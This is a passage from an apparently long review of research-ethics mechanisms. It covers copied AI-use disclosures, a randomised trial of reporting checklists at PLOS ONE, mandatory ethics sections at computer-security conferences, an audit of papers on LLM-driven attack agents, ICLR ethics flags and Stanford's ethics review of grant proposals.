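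The 95 papers had no authors in common, although Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected that they did. A program that detects AI-written text flagged the statement, so the authors may have got it from a chatbot. The copies make up less than 1% of the disclosures, but a search for exact duplicates would miss any that an author or a language model had reworded.

A copied disclosure may still be true. Nearly all the ICLR disclosures (96.5%) mentioned help with editing the paper, so thousands of authors could honestly have signed the same statement. The copied text was also more complete than most, since only 23% of ICLR disclosures included a declaration of responsibility. But readers cannot tell whether a particular paper's authors checked the text against what they had done. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that such disclosures may be "performative", meaning that authors write them to satisfy the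 policy rather than to inform anyone.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, still required a statement of broader impact in its 2026 call for papers, but told authors that "a simple statement" would do in many cases. It supplied one that authors may use verbatim if the implications of their work are well established in the field. In it, they state that their paper's goal is to advance machine learning and that there are many potential consequences for society, none of which they feel they must highlight. ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warns that ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone flags the paper.

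Authors can use this sample text in good faith after thinking hard and finding nothing unusual, but they can also use it without thinking at all. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint about testing AI agents that create their own tools, has ICML's instructions to authors in its impact section, including the sample text in quotation marks, apparently because somebody forgot to replace the template.

One preprint is not enough to judge how common such carelessness is, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many ICML authors use the ready-made text. Counting would be easy because the wording is fixed. It would be more informative from 2026 onwards, because ICML began that year to publish the original submission of each accepted paper alongside the final version and the reviews. Investigators could use these to check whether authors replaced the ready-made text after a reviewer objected.

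### The IICARus trial

None of these studies compares authors who had to answer a question with similar authors who did not. The IICARus trial at PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, made this comparison using a checklist for animal research. The trial concerned how fully scientists report their experiments, not misuse.

The checklist came from the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the animals were housed and how the scientists decided how many to use. Many journals endorsed the guidelines after they were published in 2010, but reporting did not improve much. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of whether a journal could improve reporting by asking each author for a completed checklist.

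Between March and June 2015, the researchers randomised 1,689 manuscripts that described research on live animals. PLOS ONE handled 844 of them in the usual way. For the other 845, it told authors that their manuscript could not advance until they had completed the checklist and listed the page where they addressed each item. But authors who ignored this received only one more request before their manuscripts went forward anyway, and no editor compared a completed checklist with the manuscript.

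PLOS ONE accepted 340 of the control manuscripts and 332 from the checklist group. The acceptance rates were similar, so selection at this stage probably did not distort the comparison. Two trained assessors scored each accepted paper without knowing its group, and a third settled their disagreements. The authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know a trial was under way.

The main outcome was the share of papers that complied with all 38 parts of the guidelines, which was zero in both groups. The groups also differed little on other results.

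| | Usual procedure | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 340 | 332 |
| Complied with every part of the guidelines | 0 | 0 |
| Median share of relevant parts reported | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Reported how the animals were kept | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Reported whether they assigned animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Reported whether assessors were blind to treatment | 18.8% | 19.2% |
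| Reported a sample size calculation | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Median days in the editorial office | 6 | 9 |

Only one of the 38 parts improved by a statistically significant amount. It covered husbandry details such as temperature, lighting and food. Scientists can easily look these up and add them to a finished paper, but if they never calculated a sample size, they can only report that they didn't.

The checklist may have had a slight effect elsewhere. The checklist group did better on 29 of the guidelines' 38 parts and worse on only six, though usually by just a few percentage points. The 12-point difference in reporting random assignment is larger than chance would normally produce in a single comparison, but Hair and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance and did not test the difference for significance. They had designed the trial to detect large improvements, such as a rise from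 30% to 50% on one part, so it could have missed smaller ones. They argue that smaller gains would not have justified the extra work for authors.

Only 31 accepted papers in the checklist group lacked a checklist, and leaving them out made little difference, so refusal to fill in the form does not explain the weak result. Most authors evidently completed the checklist without bringing their papers into line with it. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* describes the same behaviour, though only three of the papers in that study came with a guideline checklist. The authors' claims on those checklists did not match their published papers. For example, some information about the animals' health and welfare was missing or marked "not relevant".

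The trial is strong evidence that a form that nobody checks has little effect on the wording of papers. It could not have detected a change in the research, because the scientists had finished their experiments before they received the request. A question about misuse might affect the wording even less, because working out who might abuse the results and how is harder than looking up the temperature of an animal room.

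### Why Nature's checklist did better

The Nature journals introduced a reporting checklist for the life sciences in 2013, with more encouraging results. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares 223 of their articles from before May 2013 with 225 from afterwards, and compares both groups with articles on similar topics in other journals. The main outcome was whether papers on live animals reported random assignment, blinding, a sample size calculation and the exclusion of any animals. According to Hair and colleagues, reporting in the Nature journals improved significantly compared with the other journals.

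The studies' different measures cannot explain the contrast. Hair and colleagues also found that 1.5% of the control papers and 0.9% of the checklist papers at PLOS ONE reported all four of those items.

Enforcement is a more likely explanation. At the Nature journals, authors had to complete the checklist while revising their manuscript. By then they had an editor's interest and a good chance of a prestigious publication, so they had a strong reason to comply. PLOS ONE made its request at submission and did not penalise authors who ignored it. Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" checklist has little or no effect if nobody checks compliance. They also suspect that a shorter list would work better.

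But the *Nature* study was not randomised, and the checklist was only one part of a wider editorial policy change. Comparison journals help to rule out trends that affected all of biology, but not other changes at *Nature* or a shift in who submitted papers there. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, which uses software to score papers, also shows a rise at *Nature* after it began pressing authors on these matters in 2013 and 2014. The score for *PNAS*, which had published several reports calling for more rigour, barely moved between 2015 and 2019. Not every item improved. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell* in 2013 and 2015 and found no significant change at either journal in how often papers gave the sex of the animals.

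Other trials suggest that asking the questions earlier, or putting them to someone else, is not enough. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave medical researchers templates with the reporting questions built in, to use throughout the writing. They found no reliable evidence that this made papers more complete than only telling authors which guideline to use.

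*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* covers two trials of reminders to reviewers. In one, journals emailed reviewers the ten most important and poorly reported items for clinical trials and asked them to request anything missing. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* says recent evidence shows no added benefit when reviewers use the checklists instead of authors. Hair and colleagues cite earlier work in which checks during peer review did improve reporting, so the evidence on reviewers is mixed. A reviewer can ignore a reminder, as an author can, but an editor can hold back a paper until the missing information arrives.

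Editors would find it harder to enforce a question about misuse this way. They can check in a minute whether a paper mentions random assignment, but judging whether its authors have overlooked a dangerous use requires someone who understands both the method and the people who might abuse it.

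## Mandatory ethics sections in computer security

If requiring researchers to assess misuse can change what they publish, it should do so in computer security. Researchers in this field look for weaknesses in software, devices and networks, and many of their papers describe attacks, so the risk of misuse is obvious. Reviewers know how attackers operate and can often tell when an author has overlooked a danger. The main conferences can also reject a paper for a missing or poor ethics section.

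The ethics sections cover both misuse of the published results and harm from the research itself, such as an experiment that crashes a live website.

### From one sentence to a compulsory section

Hantke, Dralle and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, traced the ethics rules through 99 calls for papers from the field's four leading conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. Around 2009, researchers were arguing over whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals control. Those arguments led to the Menlo Report of 2012, a set of ethical principles for computing research. USENIX Security added one sentence about ethics to its call for papers in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017.

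A controversy in 2021 led security conferences to set up research ethics committees. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without asking the developers' consent. IEEE S&P accepted their paper, and the researchers withdrew it after the developers objected. Their university's IRB had decided that the study did not involve human subjects. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up their committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too.

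The committees are a form of institutional review. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide. By then the researchers have finished their experiments, so the review can stop publication but cannot undo any harm to the people studied.

In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences to require researchers to assess the ethics of their own work. Every paper needed an ethics section, and authors got an extra page for this and for a statement on sharing their data and code. They also had to attest that they had considered the ethics of the research and believed that their next steps, such as publication, were ethical.

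According to Hantke and colleagues, the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they had no ethics section. Enforcement was much stricter than at PLOS ONE, where authors could ignore the animal research checklist without penalty. But the chairs only enforced that a section was present, so a paper on a dangerous tool could go on to peer review with a complete section while harmless work was rejected for lacking one.

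For 2026, USENIX asked for more substantive ethics statements. By default, authors had to identify everyone their work might affect, describe the possible harms, and state which ones they had and had not mitigated. They also had to explain separately why they had gone ahead with the research and why they had gone ahead with publication. In its guidelines, USENIX told authors to start thinking about ethics as early as possible and acknowledged that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research or not to publish it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics statement was inadequate or had the wrong title.

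At least one laboratory tried to improve its own research process by building this analysis into its planning. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) grew out of that attempt and gives worked examples that other teams can use when they plan a study or write their ethics section.

### The 2026 rules compared

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences. In the table, "conditional" means a conference requires the item only in some cases or only encourages it, and a dash means Happe and Cito found no such rule.

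| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Discussion of dual use | Telling vendors about vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
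| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | – | Required | – | – | – |
| ACM AsiaCCS | – | – | – | – | – |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers that do not address ethics sufficiently, but none requires every author to discuss dual use. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS say only a sentence or two about ethics, so authors there have to guess what an adequate statement contains. Even at USENIX Security, where the rules on mitigation were strictest, authors could comply by listing the harms they had left unmitigated.

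The USENIX mandate lasted for two editions of the conference. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (July 2026) made the ethics section "no longer mandatory" for the 2027 conference, though strongly encouraged. Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the conference can reject papers on ethical grounds. The organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want authors and reviewers to concentrate on work with new or substantial risks.

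NeurIPS made a similar change after one year, and far fewer of its papers then discussed impact. USENIX Security will publish its first papers under the voluntary rule in early 2027. Investigators can then check whether security researchers also stop writing about ethics.

### What papers contained before the mandate

For *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading conferences published in 2024, when none of the conferences required an ethics section. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers, or 73%. Another 270 had a separate ethics section, and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere in the text.

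Many of the 839 papers may have had little to discuss. Most presented theory, proofs, better system designs or ways to detect vulnerabilities, and did not report specific weaknesses. But a method that finds vulnerabilities faster can help attackers as well as defenders.

Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038 (21%). Researchers who build attack tools often need no approval, but those who study people often need it from a review board, so they have usually had to think about ethics before they write the paper.

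Only 159 papers (14%) discussed mitigating risks or balancing them against benefits. More papers (257, or 22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, which usually means telling the company responsible so that it can fix them. Some authors also changed what they released without any mandate. In one paper, for example, they did not name the brands of the vulnerable devices, citing ethical concerns.

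Results were similar for research on attacks against language models. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from language-research conferences and journals and found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them. Misuse came up in 37% of the papers. None clearly reported that a model's developer had been told about a weakness before publication, although many used older models or ones the researchers had trained themselves.

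Mentions of ethics in security papers were already becoming more common before the mandate, and any study of its effect would have to allow for that. Hantke and colleagues searched papers for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "review board". These terms were almost absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22% of papers at the four conferences and 28% at USENIX Security. A study could compare USENIX Security with CCS before and after 2025, since CCS did not require every paper to have an ethics section, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Such a study would need to look at what researchers released as well as count ethics sections, because the count alone would mostly show that they had obeyed the rule.

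### What researchers think the sections achieve

Hantke and colleagues also interviewed 20 security researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. Half were senior, most of whom had chaired a conference's programme or ethics committee, and half were junior, mostly doctoral students. Eighteen of the 20 named goals such as raising researchers' awareness of ethics, in addition to preventing harm.

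More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One said of the 2025 conference, "I thought more about ethics than I did for any other conference," and now starts new papers with an ethics analysis. A conference chair argued that the section should be mandatory for everyone because the most troubling papers come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to them, and who would therefore skip a voluntary section.

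Another chair said almost everyone they had talked to hated the rule, mainly because of the rejections. Six interviewees thought some work, such as cryptography or analyzing code on a researcher's own computer, needed no detailed discussion. Some researchers in these areas did not know what to write. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines every year.

Several interviewees feared that strict rules would lead authors to do the minimum, for example by having a language model write the section. One compared this to complex password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and made their accounts less secure. Two junior researchers did describe copying text from other papers or using a language model to write their sections. A senior researcher expected authors to stop doing this as they got used to the rule and reviewers commented on weak sections.

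A language model can produce a plausible list of stakeholders and harms for almost any project, so a reader may not be able to tell whether an author used it to express a careful analysis or to avoid doing the analysis. The presence of an ethics section is therefore weaker evidence of reflection than it would have been a few years ago.

The interviews are good evidence of how the sections can work and fail, but not of how often, because people who agree to discuss research ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The interviewees also talk about reflection and writing, which can improve without any change to the experiment or the release.

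Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors could answer four short questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and use the answers to certify that they don't need to write a full discussion. This would spare cryptographers some work, but it would create an opt-out like the one at NeurIPS. Authors who fail to see a danger would judge their own exemption.

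Most interviewees were more positive about the ethics committees, though some worried that technical reviewers might not flag every problematic paper. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds by one leading conference and accepted by another. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee while planning a project. Two senior researchers recalled that such a service had existed but closed for lack of interest, partly because the authors who most needed advice might not think to ask for it.

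### Acknowledging and mitigating dual use

Autonomous attack agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an attack on a computer system. They are among the clearest cases of dual use in the field, because companies can use them to test their own defences and criminals can use them to attack someone else's network. Happe and Cito, who have built such agents, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced one, and scored each paper on questions drawn from the Menlo Report and the 2026 conference rules.

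| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A measure to protect the experiment or its immediate target | 49 | 91% |
| Acknowledgement of dual use | 31 | 57% |
| Public release of the code | 21 | 39% |
| A concrete mitigation | 8 | 15% |
| Code withheld or access restricted for security reasons | 4 | 7% |

The measures that protected the experiment included running the agent in an isolated environment and having a person approve its actions. Most of these teams had therefore thought about how their agent could cause harm, at least in their own laboratory. These safeguards make accidents during the study less likely, but they do little to stop someone who downloads the agent and removes them.

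Happe and Cito counted three things as concrete mitigations: telling a vendor or model developer about a weakness, restricting access to the agent, and advising defenders specifically on how to counter this type of agent. If general security advice also counts, the number of papers with a mitigation rises from eight to 17. In 23 papers, the researchers did not say whether their code was available. Even if they had all withheld it to prevent misuse, 16 of the 54 papers would still have no mitigation.

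An acknowledgement of dual use is a poor sign that the authors have restricted anything. Seven of the 31 papers that mentioned dual use reported a concrete mitigation, compared with one of the 23 that didn't mention it, a difference that could be due to chance. Papers that released code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often (70%) than the rest (44%), perhaps because authors who planned to release a tool felt more need to discuss its dangers.

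The audit is a baseline rather than a test of the mandates, because most of the papers predate the 2026 rules and 19 of the 54 were preprints. Happe and Cito scored only what the papers reported, so they would have missed any precaution a team took but didn't mention.

Happe and Cito predict that the gap may persist under the mandates, because authors can meet most of the requirements by documenting stakeholders and harms. Only 20 of the papers had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P required in 2026, and only four explicitly weighed harms against benefits and explained the decision to go ahead. Authors could fix both shortcomings by adding a page to the paper. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask authors instead what concrete steps they have taken to prevent misuse and what remaining harm they accept.

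### The case for publishing attacks

Researchers who release an attack tool may still have assessed its risk. Lent and colleagues explain that security researchers have largely rejected "security through obscurity", the attempt to protect systems by keeping their weaknesses secret. Secrets are hard to keep, and relying on them creates false confidence. Attackers may also discover a weakness on their own, and silence then leaves only the defenders uninformed.

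Working code also lets defenders test their own systems without rebuilding the attack from a written description. Lent and colleagues therefore treat it as a shortcoming that 36% of the papers they examined had no usable public code. A study that counted every withheld tool as a success would reach the opposite conclusion about the same papers.

Immediate publication can also cause harm, because attackers can often exploit a weakness faster than defenders can fix it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers privately tell the company responsible and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. This delays the release of the results but does not keep them secret. Under the 2026 guidelines, USENIX could reject a paper if its authors had not told the responsible company before submission and gave no convincing reason for waiting. Authors therefore could not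 comply just by adding a general paragraph about risk.

Coordinated disclosure is less useful for attack agents. Most of the agents that Happe and Cito examined automate known techniques, and only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability, which the researchers disclosed to the vendor. No single company can fix the weaknesses that such an agent exploits. The agent can also become more dangerous after publication, as the language models that run it improve, but only two papers acknowledged this. But known techniques give attackers less of an advantage than a new vulnerability would, and defenders can counter many of them with ordinary precautions.

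The disagreement is therefore over whether a particular release helps defenders more than attackers. The audit did not track who used the agents, so it cannot settle this, but it does show that many authors did little to help defenders benefit. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 16 reported no countermeasures, not even general security advice. A team could reasonably decide to publish its agent, but readers cannot judge whether it weighed the risk unless it gives its reasons.

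Conferences also push authors towards release. USENIX introduced its ethics requirement in 2025 together with an open-science policy, which requires authors to share their code and data or explain why they cannot. secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy* warns that a paper will be rejected if its authors fail to comply, even after conditional acceptance. USENIX accepts the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold a tool. But because the two rules were introduced together, a change in how many tools researchers withheld after 2025 could not be attributed to the ethics section alone. For 2027, USENIX has kept the open-science statement compulsory but made the ethics section optional, so authors must explain a decision to withhold an attack tool but not a decision to release one.

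## Ethics flags raised by reviewers at ICLR

Authors write the statements, checklists and ethics sections described so far, so a danger they overlook may never come up. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the ethics statement is optional, but any reviewer can flag a paper for ethical concerns. ICLR also publishes the papers it rejects, so outsiders can check whether authors acted on a concern after rejection, when the conference no longer had any power over them.

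### What happens after a flag

ICLR tells reviewers in its 2026 guide to report whether a paper may violate the conference's code of ethics and, if so, why. The area chair overseeing the paper's review then works with the programme chairs and an ethics board to resolve any reported case.

Ethics specialists do not examine every flagged paper. According to *Ethics Review Process for ICLR 2023*, the chairs went through 190 flagged papers that year and dealt with some themselves, including those flagged for plagiarism. The ethics committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail, and five had to satisfy the committee before ICLR fully accepted them. The chairs gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, so researchers with a lower-scoring paper may have heard about the ethical concern only from the reviewer who flagged it.

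Flags also cover much more than misuse. The ICML review form reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) has separate boxes for discrimination, inappropriate applications, research practice, privacy and security, and research integrity. ICLR uses six categories, and the study of its flags does not break down the results by category.

### Why ICLR's flagged papers can be followed

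ICLR publishes the reviews and the authors' replies with each paper, and authors cannot delete a paper even if they withdraw it. They may submit a rejected paper elsewhere, "modified or not". An investigator can therefore read the reviewer's objection, the authors' answer and the next public version of the paper.

Many researchers dislike ICLR's practice of publishing rejected manuscripts. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine-learning conferences. Only 27.1% supported the practice, and about 30% said they sometimes avoid conferences that follow it. Authors with contentious papers may be especially likely to avoid ICLR. If so, its flagged papers would not be typical of the field.

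### How the study worked

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, and searched the reviews for ethics flags. They found 2,498 flagged papers, or about 5%. NeurIPS reported a rate of 3.77% for 2023. The 2021 ICLR reviews had no public flags, and the yearly count rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, partly because ICLR received far more papers.

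Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team looked for later versions of these in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Because authors often change a paper's title, the team also searched by surname and by distinctive words from the abstract. They narrowed the 6,618 candidates to the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and kept the 446 pairs that were clearly the same project.

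For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and put the change in one of five categories. They recorded changes to wording, to procedures (such as consent or data access) and to methods (such as the models or experimental design).

| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None observable | 217 | 49% |
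| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 370 papers (83%), the authors did not change the methods and procedures that the reviewer had questioned. In the other 76 (17%), some authors added safety evaluations, new data-labelling procedures, or leakage checks, which test whether data has ended up where it should not be. Others introduced consent or IRB review, removed identifying details, or changed who could get the data. Nishi and colleagues do not count these steps separately, so the number of teams that made misuse harder is unknown. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep it consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed.

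### Concessions that lapse after rejection

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes and kinds of concern. Eleven appeared to show a change in the research and eight showed none. They classed the other six as "pre-existing practices", which suggests that the researchers were already doing what the reviewer wanted. Some of the 76 changes could be of this kind too, since a paper that first mentions ethics approval in its second version may describe approval the researchers already had.

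Authors often replied to the ethics criticism at length and conceded part of it, but some of these concessions were missing from the later paper. This is probably because reviewers can raise a paper's score after a good reply but have no further influence once ICLR rejects it. The next conference's reviewers may never learn what the authors promised. Some authors may also have conceded points they never believed, just to be agreeable. The study doesn't count the dropped concessions, so it is hard to say how common they are.

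Ethics was seldom the main obstacle to publication. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers raised an ethical concern, while the others discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6 and the others gave it a 4 or 5. An author resubmitting that paper to another conference had more reason to address the technical complaints than the ethical ones.

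Three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to an interview. One had mostly added tables and metrics, and said peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. This author compared review to a "coin flip".

The remaining interviewee had done much more, cutting the part that reviewers disliked and recruiting 5,000 people for another round of labelling. This author accepted several criticisms as fair but described the central one as "really about my presentation". A coder comparing the two versions of the paper might have attributed a large change to the flag when the author explained it differently. Three interviews are too few to show how often this happens.

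### Does the 17% measure the effect of flags?

The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Some of the 76 teams would probably have made the same changes without a flag, so the results for the matched papers make flags look more effective than they were.

Other omissions could make flags look less effective than they are. ICLR lets authors revise a paper during the review discussion, and Nishi and colleagues do not say whether they compared the later paper with the original submission or the revision. If they used the revision, they would have missed any changes the authors had already made for the reviewers. The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted. ICLR had the most power over the authors it accepted because it could require them to fix a problem before publication.

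Authors often ignore other kinds of criticism too after a rejection. *The effect of peer review on the improvement of rejected manuscripts* (2021) covers 250 manuscripts that an orthopaedic journal rejected. Other journals published 200 of them, and the authors had addressed 34% of the reviewers' 609 substantive suggestions. At ICLR, authors changed at least the wording in 51% of the matched papers. The fields and measures differ, but the comparison gives no sign that authors take ethics flags less seriously than other comments.

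The results of such comparisons depend heavily on the measure used. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* (Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2017) cites two studies. In one, of a chemistry journal, 94% of 1,021 rejected manuscripts appeared elsewhere more or less unchanged. In the other, of a dermatology journal, 82% of 101 later papers included at least one change that a reviewer had suggested.

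A flag may also be mistaken, in which case the authors were right not to change the research. ACL Rolling Review warns its reviewers that using data or human annotators is not in itself a reason for ethics review. Among the flagged papers at NeurIPS 2021 that two ethics reviewers assessed, neither reviewer saw a problem in about 35%. If the same share of the 446 ICLR flags were unfounded, about 290 would be valid. Even if all 76 changes were among those 290, the proportion of flags with a change would rise only to 26%.

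Inconsistent flagging could help supply the missing comparison group. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) attribute the small overlap between two NeurIPS committees' flags to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. Many papers with the same problems as flagged ones must therefore go unflagged largely by chance. Researchers could match flagged ICLR papers with similar unflagged ones, such as those that used the same kind of data, and follow both groups, but nobody appears to have done this.

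### The 1,411 papers without a match

Of the 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR rejected or the authors withdrew, the team found no confirmed later version of 1,411 (76%). Methods or procedures changed in another 76. The share of projects that were changed or abandoned is therefore 4% if none of the 1,411 were, and 80% if all of them were. Both figures include changes and abandonments for any reason, so the share that flags caused could be below 4%.

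The upper bound is very unlikely, because most rejected papers never reappear anyway. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) found that 71.2% of the 24,900 papers that ICLR did not accept between 2017 and 2025 never reappeared in any indexed source. The share for flagged papers was about five percentage points higher. If flags caused the whole gap, they ended about 90 projects, slightly more than the 76 in which authors changed the research.

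But the gap may have other causes. Huang matched papers mainly by title and so missed some that authors had renamed. Nishi and colleagues searched more widely but discarded doubtful matches. Flagged papers may also be weaker on average, and a plagiarised paper may disappear for reasons unrelated to misuse.

Many flagged papers from the 2026 conference may also still reappear. That conference accounts for 44% of all the flags, and its authors learned the decisions in January, at most eight months before the study came out. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, searched years later for 1,264 papers that NeurIPS had rejected in 2014 and found 680, or 54%.

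The 2026 review was also unusual because the identities of many authors and reviewers leaked during the discussion (ICLR, 2026). The chairs froze the discussion and reset all scores to their earlier values, so authors could no longer raise their scores by making concessions.

Finally, the search relied on titles and abstracts, so it favoured papers that had changed little. It could easily miss a paper if the team had replaced its dataset, method and title. Casnici and colleagues, who had the same difficulty, traced only 183 of 456 manuscripts that a social simulation journal had rejected, and thought some of the others might have changed beyond recognition. The 17% is therefore good evidence about papers that came back in recognisable form, but much weaker evidence about all flagged projects.

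### Carrying flags over to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would confidentially give the category of the concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern, while the ordinary reviewers and area chairs would learn nothing about the paper's history. The new conference would not have to agree with the earlier reviewer.

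Conferences have tried broader versions of this. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2020 NeurIPS required anyone resubmitting a rejected paper to declare what they had changed. The AI conference IJCAI went further that year and required authors to include the earlier reviews in full.

The main objection is that knowing about an earlier rejection may prejudice reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues asked 133 novice reviewers to assess 19 papers and told a randomly chosen group that their paper had been rejected before. That group scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Of the researchers surveyed by Rao and colleagues, 41% ranked this bias as the most important effect of fully open review. Confidential disclosure would remove much of the risk, although the ethics reviewer would still know about the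 flag. At ICLR, anyone who finds the old submission can already read the flag.

Authors might also hide a flag, or describe a new paragraph as a change to the research. ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML all use the same online platform, OpenReview, so they could check the declarations by sharing their records. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, did something similar in 2017, when it automatically shared reviews with some earlier conferences.

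A rule requiring authors to disclose earlier flags is harder to make fair when flags are so inconsistent. An author who had one overcautious reviewer would have to answer the same charge again, while another author who used the same dataset but wasn't flagged would have nothing to disclose. A second opinion could clear the first author, but it would not find the second author's problem. The ICLR 2027 submission deadline is in the same month as the proposal, and that year's rules do not require authors to disclose earlier flags.

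### Reviewing projects earlier

Nishi and colleagues also propose an ethics review before authors can submit a full paper, while they can still change the data or the experiments. This would address the timing problem at NeurIPS, where reviewers assessed finished work.

An early round of review would also need many more reviewers, and conferences are already short of them. Because of this shortage, ICLR limited authors to 20 papers each for 2027, or one if their team included no qualified reviewer. An early round would also have to cover projects that never become papers. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) warns conferences to consider the burden on volunteers. It recommends a small, separate ethics committee for flagged papers, which would take much less of volunteers' time but would still review the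 work after the experiments.

Researchers also often choose a conference only when they have results, and may submit to several before one accepts the paper. Unless conferences recognised each other's early reviews, a team could face a new review with each resubmission. A team that disliked the outcome could still post its paper online. A funder, by contrast, can withhold money before the research starts.

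## Stanford's ethics review as a condition of funding

Since 2020, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has released AI grants only after researchers have assessed their project's risks to society and an interdisciplinary panel has responded. This process, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), takes place before the research starts, whereas researchers submitting to NeurIPS wrote their impact statements at the end of their research.

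The idea came from a rejected grant application. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls an email in which a fellow applicant, the philosopher Debra Satz, mentioned that institutional review boards (IRBs) look at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. The US is the only one of the 22 countries compared in *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) that bars its review boards from considering these wider effects. Many AI projects never go before an IRB, but Bernstein realised that their researchers still have to apply for money.

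### How the review works

Researchers submit a short ESR statement with their grant proposal. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, they describe the project's main risks to society, to groups within it and to other societies. They also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the research design applies those principles. Few applicants have any training in ethics, so the template includes common concerns and questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions.

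HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and sends only those it wants to fund to a panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. The panelists read the statements and, over one to two weeks, send each team comments that may raise new risks, propose further mitigations or suggest people to consult. The researchers reply in writing, and their replies become part of the statement, along with any specific mitigations they promise. The panelists can ask for another round if they are not satisfied. Once they are satisfied, they recommend that HAI release the money.

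HAI makes the final funding decision. The panel's job, according to The Stanford Daily, is to analyse a project's unintended consequences, not to decide whether it deserves funding. If the panelists conclude that no feasible mitigation would be enough, they discuss this with the team and inform the funder. The organisers describe that last step in a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024), but give no example of it. In practice, the panel's main power over a reluctant team is to delay its funding.

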